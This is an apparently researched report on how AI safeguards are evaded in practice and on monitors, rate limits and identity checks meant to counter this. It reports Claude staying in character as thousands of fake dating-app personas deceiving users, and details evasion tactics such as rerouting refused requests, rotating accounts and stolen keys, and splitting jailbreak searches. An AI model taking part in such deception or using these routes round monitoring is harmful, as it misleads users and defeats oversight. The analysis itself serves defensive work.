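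Some misuse met hardly any resistance. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. These personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments behind it. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Jailbreak tests don't measure this kind of misuse because they use openly harmful requests.

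### Changing the target instead of the text

Laboratory comparisons count the calls needed to get past a fixed target model's safeguards. Real users can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up after its safeguards degraded their results. They moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

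An AI platform for life scientists automatically sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Its developers also wrote a test that failed if certain forbidden biology prompts reached Claude. The platform's users could therefore get around a refusal with one rerouted request instead of a long search.

Switching models can mean getting worse help. A researcher working on dangerous forms of bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the safeguards on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that these models helped the researcher much less than a stronger one would have. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but the researcher's use of weaker models is at least consistent with the estimate. Zhipu's researchers lost less by switching because they could use another company's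 best model.

Attackers can also use models that anyone can download. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, on attackers who use older open models. Loui calls these models' safeguards "easy to overcome" and says that at worst an attacker can start a new session and "try, try again". This is the simplest form of repeated sampling, and Loui says it worked well enough for many attackers. Loui gives no number of attempts, so the remark confirms that attackers use this method but can't be used to check the success rates in the experiments.

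OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. A refusal from one company's model therefore doesn't show that a project stopped. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

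### Networks of accounts

Most experiments run on a few accounts, and some researchers had exemptions from bans. The distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts under false names. The table gives the figures that Anthropic published for four labs, with averages calculated from them. The published figures cover different periods, and the one for Alibaba is from its busiest day.

| Lab | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
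|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |

By volume alone, an account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary user. The average may hide large differences, since some accounts in a network sit idle while others send most of the requests. These labs were collecting answers or relaying their customers' requests, not searching for a jailbreak. Even so, networks of this size could handle a search as large as any described so far. Davies and colleagues used 660,000 queries in their attack on Anthropic's filter. That would be about five hours of traffic at Alibaba's peak rate, or 22 days at Moonshot's, if the search could run in parallel and the provider closed no accounts.

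Anthropic closed accounts, and the labs replaced them. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The operator of the life-science platform regained access within days of a ban and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Anthropic's earlier report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to spot. The report attributes more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts to three labs.

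Smaller operators also spread their work over several accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented political news, partly to get around the platform's limits. Google describes services that register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and switch accounts to get past usage limits.

### Stolen and resold access

An attacker with a stolen key, the code that identifies a paying customer to the provider, can call the target model at the owner's expense. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, using software that rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. If a monitor flags such requests, the owner is the first to come under suspicion, and the attacker loses only a key, which is easy to replace if the attacker has others.

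Other attackers buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed their low cost partly to these resellers and to cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. This applies to the networks under attack, where automated tools leave many traces, and the company running the AI model might not notice the misuse.

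People who buy resold access can also get a different model from the one they paid for. One group that Anthropic investigated advertised cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details. Moonshot answered some requests for its own Kimi model with Claude. Anyone running a search through such a service would be tuning text on the wrong model, and would learn how well the text works on the intended model only when they tried it there.

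### Who decides which cases become public

Data on banned accounts covers only those that a provider noticed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans chosen because they had enough detail to study. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Neither figure shows what share of misuse the companies catch.

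The detailed case studies are even less representative. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable and novel, not typical. A person who got an answer on the seventh try and never came back would be a poor subject for such a report, even if that were the most common kind of jailbreak. The cases therefore can't confirm or contradict the low query counts in the experiments.

The companies also have interests in what they publish. Anthropic accuses its competitors in its distillation reports, and in the February one it argues for American export controls on advanced chips. It says it identified the labs from technical records and, in some cases, with help from industry partners, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence. The numbers of accounts and exchanges are probably more reliable than the claims about motives, because Anthropic can count them directly.

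A provider may also have reasons to withhold trial counts, because the next attacker could learn from a number like 12,000 roughly how long to persist. Sometimes the provider has no count to publish. Users of the life-science platform reached Claude through services that keep no conversation data, and a model running on the attacker's own computer sends nothing to any provider. Nor does a provider see the failed attempts of a seller or an author who practises on an open model and publishes only the version that worked.

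## Monitoring that looks across queries and accounts

When a lab tried 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, Anthropic received every failed attempt. A filter that judges one conversation at a time makes little use of such a record, because it treats the last attempt exactly like the first. An attempt that scores just below its threshold passes and doesn't count against the next one.

Suppose a filter gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8, and that 2% of harmless conversations score between 0.5 and 0.8. A single score of 0.6 is then weak evidence of an attack, but ten scores between 0.5 and 0.8 in an account's last 20 conversations are much stronger evidence. If the scores were independent, a harmless account would have less than a 1 in 600 billion chance of producing that pattern. In practice they aren't independent, since a security engineer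 may ask about attacks all day, so a monitor that adds up suspicion scores will also flag some honest people.

The pattern may also appear only across accounts. Anthropic describes a prompt that asks for data analysis with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts and all target the same narrow capability. One way to find such patterns is stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with earlier ones.

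### Score, group and review

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups similar conversations across accounts while requests are still coming in. First, a standard monitor, a language model that reads one conversation, gives the new request a suspicion score. The system then turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the centre of each existing group of conversations. The conversation joins the nearest group if it is close enough and otherwise starts a new one. The system keeps the most suspicious conversations in each group, regardless of account, and drops exact duplicates.

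Most requests go no further. A request gets a second check by a language model if it is suspicious but not enough to refuse, or if the evidence from its group reaches a threshold. The system measures that evidence by adding up the group's highest scores. If it adds the top three and the threshold is 1.5, conversations that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6 trigger a review, although a filter that judged each one separately would have passed them all. The language model then reads the new request alongside the related conversations and decides whether to refuse it.

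Grouping keeps the process fast. With a million stored conversations in 5,000 groups, a new conversation needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Because reviews are rare, the system added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic that mixed harmless coding and web conversations with hacking campaigns run across separate accounts. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses any request.

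| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the lead is 6 to 12 points in the first comparison and 11 in the second, at different false-positive rates. But with more harmless traffic, the stateful monitor needed a false-positive rate of 4.30% to catch about as many campaigns as it did at 2.35% to 3.09% with less. A large commercial service may have far more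 than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, although it wasn't designed to, because the testers reused variants of the same attack in new sessions and under new names. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a request. Within a single conversation, the likelihood rose early, then levelled off. This is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison because the testers chose their own methods, but it fits how automated jailbreak searches work, since they try dozens of versions of one request.

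### The base-rate problem

A false-positive rate of 1.47% sounds low, but in a million harmless conversations it means 14,700 wrong refusals. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, *H* the number of harmless conversations, *r* the share of campaigns caught and *A* the number of campaigns. The number of wrong refusals for each campaign caught is then

$$\frac{f\,H}{r\,A}$$

With 100 campaigns among a million harmless conversations, the stateful monitor would wrongly refuse about 223 conversations for each campaign it caught, compared with 267 for the standard monitor. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007% to reduce this to one wrong refusal per campaign caught. The true figure would be higher than 223 if the monitor catches a smaller share of campaigns when they are this rare.

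Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A wrong refusal annoys an honest user, who may have to try again. Automatically closing the user's account would be much worse. If staff instead spent five minutes checking each of the 14,700 cases, it would take 1,225 hours, or about 30 weeks for one person.

The attacker's losses also depend on how the provider responds. If the provider closes every account in a flagged group, an attacker can lose several accounts to a single flag, which raises the expected loss *E[L]* in the cost formula. The same rule would make each false positive more harmful, since it could shut out a whole company whose employees ask similar questions.

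### Judging a window of traffic

A monitor can also skip individual conversations and ask whether the overall mix of queries looks unusual. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, took this approach to detect model copying, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. Their detector compares a window of 1,500 queries with samples of past harmless queries, using

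$$\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where *k* is the similarity of two queries, *x* and *x′* are queries from the new window, *y* and *y′* are past queries, and the bars denote averages. If the two sets have the same mix of topics, queries are as similar across the sets as within them and the result is near zero. A set of queries concentrated on one subject raises it. To choose the alarm threshold, Liu and colleagues compare harmless samples with one another and take the 95th percentile of the results, so they don't need any examples of attacks.

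The detector flagged only 0.3% of harmless windows. It flagged 59.0% of windows in which attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, 93.7% when they made up 10%, and all windows when they made up 25% or more. It worked poorly with small windows. In a test on a subset of the data, with attack queries at 5% of traffic, it caught 1.2% of attacks using windows of 100 queries and 74.4% using windows of 1,500.

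The delay is therefore 1,500 queries. A service that receives a million queries a day fills a window in about two minutes, but an attacker would have to send 50,000 of them to reach a 5% share. Someone who needs 20 tries for a jailbreak would go unnoticed in that traffic. A provider could instead apply the test to one account or a suspicious group of accounts, where the attack would make up a larger share. The search that used 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak would fill 440 windows, though Liu and colleagues tested only model copying.

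The low false-positive rate didn't carry over to another dataset. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) ran the same kind of test on real chat logs, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of cases, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Ordinary traffic changes from week to week, and ordinary users also send similar queries, for instance when hundreds of students get the same homework or a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts.

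The most robust of Khilar's own detectors looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. On 17 later weeks of data, it caught every straightforward copying campaign and raised false alarms in 1.9% of cases. It also flagged harmless evaluators every time they ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts. The campaigns in these tests made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a sample. When campaigns made up 2.5% or less, which is more realistic for a large service, Khilar found no detector that both caught them reliably and kept false alarms low.

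Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. If harmless groups that behave exactly like a campaign appear in a share π of weeks, Khilar proves that a monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch the campaign in at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

of weeks. If such a group turns up in one week out of five and the provider accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the limit is 5%. The limit applies only to monitors that use nothing but the queries. Anthropic also links accounts through network addresses, payment methods and timing. In one of Khilar's tests, a method that started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, and knew how many there were in all, found at least 96% of them by comparing queries.

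### Following related queries within a session

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called AdvGuard. It protects a service's system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave, from people who try to extract it over many queries. A classifier first blocks blatant requests. AdvGuard then links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough, so repeated rewordings form a growing network.

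Once a network has about 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high for that session. If so, a small neural network classifies the links as attack-like or not based on their arrangement, for example in a chain or around one central query. AdvGuard repeats the check every ten queries and blocks the rest of the session after a positive result.

Across four attack methods and five kinds of harmless traffic, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. It is more accurate when it waits for larger networks to form before judging them. In one example, it caught 62% of attack queries when it judged networks of 10, 97% at 20 and 98% at 30. When AdvGuard ran during two attacks that adapted to each response, the share of system prompts extracted word for word fell from 73–95% to at most 1%.

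AdvGuard's results on jailbreaks were weaker. It caught 93.65% of jailbreak queries but wrongly flagged 10.1% of harmless ones. An existing filter that reads one query at a time caught the same share and wrongly flagged 12.7%, so looking at several queries together added little. AdvGuard's network check also starts only after thirty queries. He and colleagues' combined method needed an average of 7.2 calls to get a forbidden answer from GPT-5, so most of its searches would end before the check began. A search for a universal jailbreak takes much longer, but an attacker could split it across sessions or accounts, which AdvGuard doesn't connect.

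The three monitors' error rates count different things, so the lowest one isn't necessarily the best:

| Monitor | What it judges | Earliest check across queries | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | A request with related conversations from any account | When a group has enough evidence | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations |
| Liu and colleagues | A window of traffic | After 1,500 queries | 59.0% of windows with a 5% attack share | 0.3% of windows |
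| Nayan and colleagues | Related queries in one session | After about 30 related queries | 91–100% of queries | Up to 3.4% of queries |

A million harmless queries make up 667 windows of 1,500 queries each. At Liu and colleagues' false-alarm rate, about two of those windows would set off an alarm. But an alarm applies to a whole window, so the provider still has to work out which of the 1,500 queries, if any, came from an attacker.

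### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first developed stateful monitoring for image classifiers, where an attacker looks for a tiny change to a picture that makes the model mislabel it. Such a search can take tens of thousands of nearly identical queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the search by comparing each image with earlier ones from the same account, which didn't work against people with several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, compared fingerprints of images from all users, but attackers got past that too (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). Lee, Fang and Chang explain in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) that comparing images thoroughly is too slow, so these systems used quick approximations, and attackers found similar images that the approximations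 treated as different. Accepting looser matches would catch more of these but also flag more harmless images. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect given that trade-off, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

Monitors for text have a similar weakness, because an embedding only approximates what a person is trying to do. For images, Lee and colleagues reduce false positives with a second check, which looks in the classifier's outputs for signs that each query was chosen in light of earlier answers. An attacker's queries are chosen this way, but frames from a security camera are not, even though they resemble one another. The system caught up to 100% of attacks with at most 6% false positives, compared with 42% for an earlier system.

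The same idea might help distinguish a jailbreaker from a security engineer whose questions all concern attacks. It would be less useful against someone working through a fixed list of templates, because earlier answers don't affect which template comes next. Honest users also reword a question after an unhelpful answer, so adapting queries to earlier answers wouldn't by itself prove bad intent.

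### Who can see which trials

Model providers are well placed to monitor jailbreak attempts on their own services, but for the other aims, most of the useful evidence may be outside those services.

| Aim | What the model's provider can see | What it can't see | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Attempts on its own service | Practice on open models or other companies' models | Other providers, for attempts on their models |
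| Higher product rank | Test queries that look like shopping | Drafts ranked by a surrogate | The shop: listings and their revisions |
| Better AI review | Practice reviews by its own model | Practice reviews by other models | The conference: submitted versions |
| More tool selections | Test requests to the agent | What the maker learns from marketplace statistics | The registry: descriptions, revisions and selection counts |

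Even when a provider can see the trials, it may have no reason to stop them. An author who asks for 120 reviews of slightly different abstracts leaves an obvious pattern, but asking for feedback on a draft is allowed, and the provider doesn't know which version the author will submit. The conference sees only the submitted version. Tool makers who learn from usage statistics send no test requests, so they leave even less to find.

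Shops, conferences and tool registries therefore have to look at the text people submit and how it changes. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that operators log each retrieved document's source, age and rank, along with a hash, a short code that changes whenever the text does. They also suggest looking for documents that dominate the results in unrelated sessions. In a shop, that could be a kettle listing that suddenly appears in answers to many unrelated requests, although a kettle's popularity might produce the same pattern.

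A revision history contains information that a filter on the current description misses, but a large number of revisions is weak evidence of manipulation. A careful developer who follows OpenAI's advice may revise a description often, while a seller who tests descriptions on a surrogate model first may make only one visible change.

Examining what a revision achieved seems more useful. If a listing jumps from seventh place to first after an edit that changed no facts, the shop can rank the old and new versions several times against the same rivals. If the new wording accounts for the jump, the shop could show its model a plain list of specifications instead. If agents choose a tool more often after its description is rewritten, a registry could run the same comparison and check whether the tool now completes more requests. Neither test requires knowing how many drafts the maker tried. However,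 some of the gain may be deserved if the new description is clearer.

Conferences have less to monitor, since they often receive only a finished paper. A conference that offers AI feedback before submission could keep the earlier drafts, but authors might then avoid a service that helps them find mistakes.

### Privacy and how long to keep the data

Monitoring across accounts requires a provider to keep and compare the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. In Brown and colleagues' system, a model deciding on one person's request may read excerpts from other people's conversations. Khilar warns that pooling queries can also leak information between users. For example, someone whose ordinary question is suddenly refused might guess that others have been asking something similar.

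The people exposed may not know that the provider has their data. Anthropic found that several Chinese labs had sent Claude their users' conversations with the labs' own models. These conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and some included working passwords. Anthropic found this material by investigating the labs' accounts, although the users had never chosen to send it to Anthropic.

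Keeping data for less time reduces the exposure but also erases evidence of slow searches. AdvGuard can reset its network of queries every 24 hours, but Khilar's detectors need the previous four weeks of traffic for comparison and at least eight weeks of past scores to set a threshold. Some services keep no conversation data at all, so they can't do this kind of monitoring once a conversation ends.

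A provider can store embeddings instead of full conversations, but embeddings still reveal roughly what people discussed. A reviewer also usually needs the text to tell a security engineer from an attacker. The provider could compromise by keeping embeddings for everyone and the text of only the most suspicious conversations for a limited time. Brown and colleagues found another reason to limit storage. In an early version of their monitor, ambiguous conversations stayed in the groups too long and raised the false-positive rate.

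Shops and tool registries can more easily justify keeping old versions, because product listings and tool descriptions are already public and storing them reveals little about anyone. Unpublished manuscripts are confidential, so a conference that stored every draft would need rules on who could read them and when to delete them.

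## What rate limits can and cannot do

A monitor has to work out what a request means, and sometimes gets it wrong. A rate limit only counts requests, so it is simple to run but slows honest and dishonest users alike. The minimum time a search needs is

$$T = \frac{Q}{R\,K}$$

where *Q* is the number of queries, *R* the rate allowed per account and *K* the number of accounts. The table uses an illustrative limit of 50 requests a minute. Its last column uses 4,000 a minute, the figure in Anthropic's *Rate limits* for Claude Fable 5.2 on the lowest standard tier.

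| Search | Queries | One account at 50 a minute | Ten accounts at 50 a minute | One account at 4,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for one request | 20 | 24 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Rewording an abstract | 120 | 2.4 minutes | 14 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Tool description | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Universal jailbreak of a live filter | 660,000 | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.8 hours |

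A rate limit may not slow a short search. If each attempt depends on the last response and a response takes ten seconds, the attacker can send only six requests a minute. Twenty attempts then take over three minutes, with or without a limit of 50 requests a minute.

To make a 20-query search take a whole day, a provider would have to limit each account to 20 requests a day, which an office worker could use up in a morning. A cap of 1,800 a day would not affect most individuals, and it would make the 660,000-query search take a year on one account. But a tool maker could still finish a 1,000-query search in a day, and someone with 100 accounts could finish the long search in under four days. The cap would also be too low for a business, since a shop's AI assistant that answers 50 customers a minute would reach it in 36 minutes. A plain cap that allows ordinary use can therefore hinder only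 the very largest searches, and only if extra accounts are hard to get.

### The limits in force

In its guide to rate limits, OpenAI gives three reasons for them: preventing abuse, keeping access fair and managing the load on its computers. But its example of abuse is someone who floods the service to overload it. The figures for OpenAI's flagship come from its September page *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google publishes its own rules for the Gemini models.

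| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares one limit | An organisation | An organisation or project | A project |
| Requests a minute, lowest to highest standard tier | 4,000–13,000 for Fable 5.2 | 5,000–15,000 for GPT-6 Astra | Shown in the customer's console |
| What raises the tier | Usage history and account standing | Total credit purchases | Total spending and time since first payment |
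| Limits on spending | $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month | A monthly limit for each organisation | $10 or $200 per ten minutes, by tier |

Limits on tokens may matter more than limits on requests. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute for Fable 5.2. If every answer were 1,000 tokens long, that would permit 100 requests a minute, and the 660,000-query search would take 4.6 days instead of 2.8 hours. An attacker who asked for very short answers would avoid most of that delay.

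Spending caps also work unevenly. Davies and colleagues spent $330 on their search against Anthropic's filter, which is less than the lowest monthly cap. At Fable 5.2's current price, 660,000 prompts of 500 tokens would cost $2,640 for the input alone, so a customer who stayed on the lowest tier could not finish sending them until the sixth month. But customers can move to higher tiers, and the cap two tiers above the lowest is $200,000.

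New accounts get lower rate limits than established ones. Anthropic may start them on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of its fraud prevention. Google requires $100 in payments and a three-day wait for its second paid tier, and $1,000 and 30 days for its third. An attacker who loses an established account therefore also loses the time spent building its history, which raises the expected loss *E[L]* in the cost formula.

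Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how fast a customer's traffic can grow. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers who send a million input tokens a minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. With 500-token prompts, that threshold is 2,000 requests a minute, so most of the searches in the table would finish before the rule applied.

### What another account costs

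OpenAI no longer requires a phone number to open a ChatGPT account, but its *What does phone verification look like?* says developers need one to create their first API key, the code that lets a program use the models. Phone numbers for verification are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what vendors charge to receive a verification text for a fake account. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

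Ten American verifications would cost $2.60 at that price. In the earlier illustration, the 660,000-query search used up 660 accounts. Verifying them would cost about $170 at the American price and $3,250 at the Japanese one. Many attempts would fail, though. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If failures cost as much as successes, verifying 660 accounts through the worse vendor would cost about $820.

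These are average prices across more than 500 platforms, mostly shops, games and social media, and an AI account may cost more. A paying customer also needs a payment method, and accounts that share one are easy to link. The price of a phone number is therefore a low minimum for the cost of an account.

Some attackers skip registration and buy access from someone else. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports discounts of 70% to 90% on normal subscription prices. Sellers create accounts through fake sign-ups or hijack existing ones, sometimes by stealing the token that keeps a user logged in. Buying another account this way may therefore cost less than a single legitimate subscription.

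### Counting only flagged requests

A provider can instead cap the number of suspicious requests. Suppose an account that draws ten flags in a week loses access for the rest of that week. The combined method of He et al. drew about 14 flags for each jailbreak of Claude, so one account would typically have to wait until the second week for its first success. Without one component, the same method drew about three flags per jailbreak, so the cap would barely affect it. The 660,000-query search, at one flag per hundred queries, would draw 6,600 flags and take one account almost 13 years.

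A limit on flagged queries makes a universal jailbreak much harder to find than a plain cap does, and harmless questions, such as a shopper's question about kettles, don't count towards it. It doesn't stop attackers from searching for ways to manipulate product rankings, reviews or tool selections, because their queries contain nothing to flag. How well it works against jailbreaks depends on the filter. Attackers can also adapt by making more queries that are each less likely to be flagged, as Salmani and colleagues showed for images.

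Some honest users would lose access too. Brown and colleagues' monitor has a 1.47% false-positive rate, so someone with 1,000 harmless conversations a week would get about 15 flags and be locked out, while someone with 50 would usually get one or none. In practice, the false flags would fall mostly on people such as security engineers, whose work resembles an attack.

OpenAI already has a version of this rule. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends GPT-5 high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days away. At 50 requests a minute, every search in the first table except the longest could finish well within a week. At current limits, the longest could too. The warning period gives an honest company time to find the customer responsible, but an attacker can use it to keep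 searching. OpenAI can also act sooner by blocking a single end user or holding back an answer while it runs more checks.

Anthropic's warnings to developers depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists four steps: an email, a temporary usage limit, a suspension and, for serious violations, closure. Closure can extend to other Google services, which would hurt someone using their everyday account much more than someone using a bought one. OpenAI may permanently close an account if a violation continues after a warning, or if the user gets around security controls or improperly shares keys.

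A low rate limit can even make it harder to detect abuse from stored queries. Google keeps prompts and responses for 55 days to look for abuse. If a cap kept a 660,000-query search below 12,000 queries a day, the search would take more than 55 days, and Google would delete the first queries before the last ones arrived.

### Identity checks

A passport is harder for an attacker to replace than a phone number, which costs a few cents to replace. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for access to certain capabilities and as part of routine safety measures. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans or digital IDs. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

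Identity checks mainly make jailbreaks harder, because they can be applied to the capabilities that attackers want. They do less to hinder a seller, author or tool maker, who can test drafts on a model that doesn't ask for ID. Anthropic doesn't report how much time or effort the checks add for an attacker. Clymer and colleagues propose a test that would measure this by timing how long it takes to replace a banned account.

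Evidence on whether stricter access rules work is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes research by Zilan Qian suggesting that each stricter check created a new market for evading it and did not reduce unauthorised access overall. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut model copiers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. Both could be true, because a company can give intruders fewer useful answers without reducing their number. Anthropic's figure covers all its new methods together, so it doesn't show how much identity checks contributed.

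A 99% cut in allowed requests would hinder a model copier, who needs millions of answers, much more than a jailbreaker. One per cent of Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day would still be about 30,000 requests. At that daily rate, the 660,000-query search would take 22 days.

### Giving away less with each answer

Limits on feedback reduce how much each query reveals without reducing the number of queries allowed. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, hiding token probabilities raised the number of queries needed about tenfold, and hiding the model's written reasoning had a larger effect. This is the best measurement of any limit on feedback, though it covers only models from 2025 and earlier.

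A provider can also reveal less when it refuses. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check delays some answers, and that a user whose request fails may learn only that the content can't be shown. The attacker then has no partial answer to build on. But attacks that use repeated sampling or fixed templates don't use the wording of a refusal, so they would need as many tries as before.

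Honest users need refusals to be explained more than attackers do. OpenAI advises people whose allowed requests fail to narrow them and try again, which looks much like a jailbreak search. The less a refusal explains, the more attempts these users are likely to make, and a monitor that looks for repeated rewording may count each attempt as suspicious.

Coarser feedback has different effects on the other aims:

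- A shopping assistant has to show customers its ranking. It could list three kettles instead of ten, so a seller in seventh place would see no change until an edit reached the top three. Shoppers would have less choice, and the seller could still rank all ten with a surrogate.
- A conference that offers AI feedback before submission could give comments without a score. Most of the gain in Kaneko's test depended on seeing scores. But an author can buy them from another model, at about $1 for 120 reviews.
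- A tool marketplace could publish selection counts monthly instead of weekly, so a ten-round search based on them would take ten months instead of ten weeks. It could also round selection rates to the nearest ten percentage points, which would hide most small improvements.

Delaying the marketplace's figures may achieve little, because a tool maker can run the same 1,000 trials privately for about $14 at the highest prices calculated earlier. However, the maker can't easily buy a sample of real users' requests. Sneh and colleagues' search did about 20 percentage points worse on DeepSeek when both the requests and the rival tools' descriptions were hidden. Rival descriptions are usually public, so a marketplace controls only part of that difference. Coarser figures would also make it harder for honest developers to notice that agents had stopped using a tool because it was broken.

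### Costs to honest users and small developers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. For the previous half-year, it reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%.

The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans, but they don't show what share of bans were wrong, because not everyone appeals. Someone with thousands of false accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, and an honest person may give up and use another company's model. The rise in successful appeals could come from more mistaken bans or more lenient review. Either way, tens of thousands of people wrongly lost access.

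Small developers can be penalised for what their customers do. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if an app doesn't tell OpenAI which end user sent each request, the developer's whole organisation may be suspended because of one user's suspicious activity. Developers can prevent this by attaching a coded identifier for each user. OpenAI also expects them to stop blocked users from coming back under new accounts. Large AI companies have the same problem with their own services, but they have more staff to work on it.

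Users can be blocked even when they stay within the numerical limits. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports complaints from paying developers whom Google had blocked without warning for connecting its coding tool to outside software. They said they had kept to their subscriptions' formal limits and that an error message would have been fairer.

Identity checks put a different burden on users. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports worries about what happens to the documents. Anthropic says its contractor Persona stores them, that Anthropic can view them when needed, for example during an appeal, and that nobody uses them to train models. People without a valid physical photo ID can't pass the check.

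### Protected access for researchers

Researchers who test safeguards have to send the requests that the safeguards are meant to catch. Without their exemption from bans, Davies and colleagues might have had to buy hundreds of accounts, as a criminal would. Protected access would let more outsiders check the companies' own figures and their claim that newer models are harder to break.

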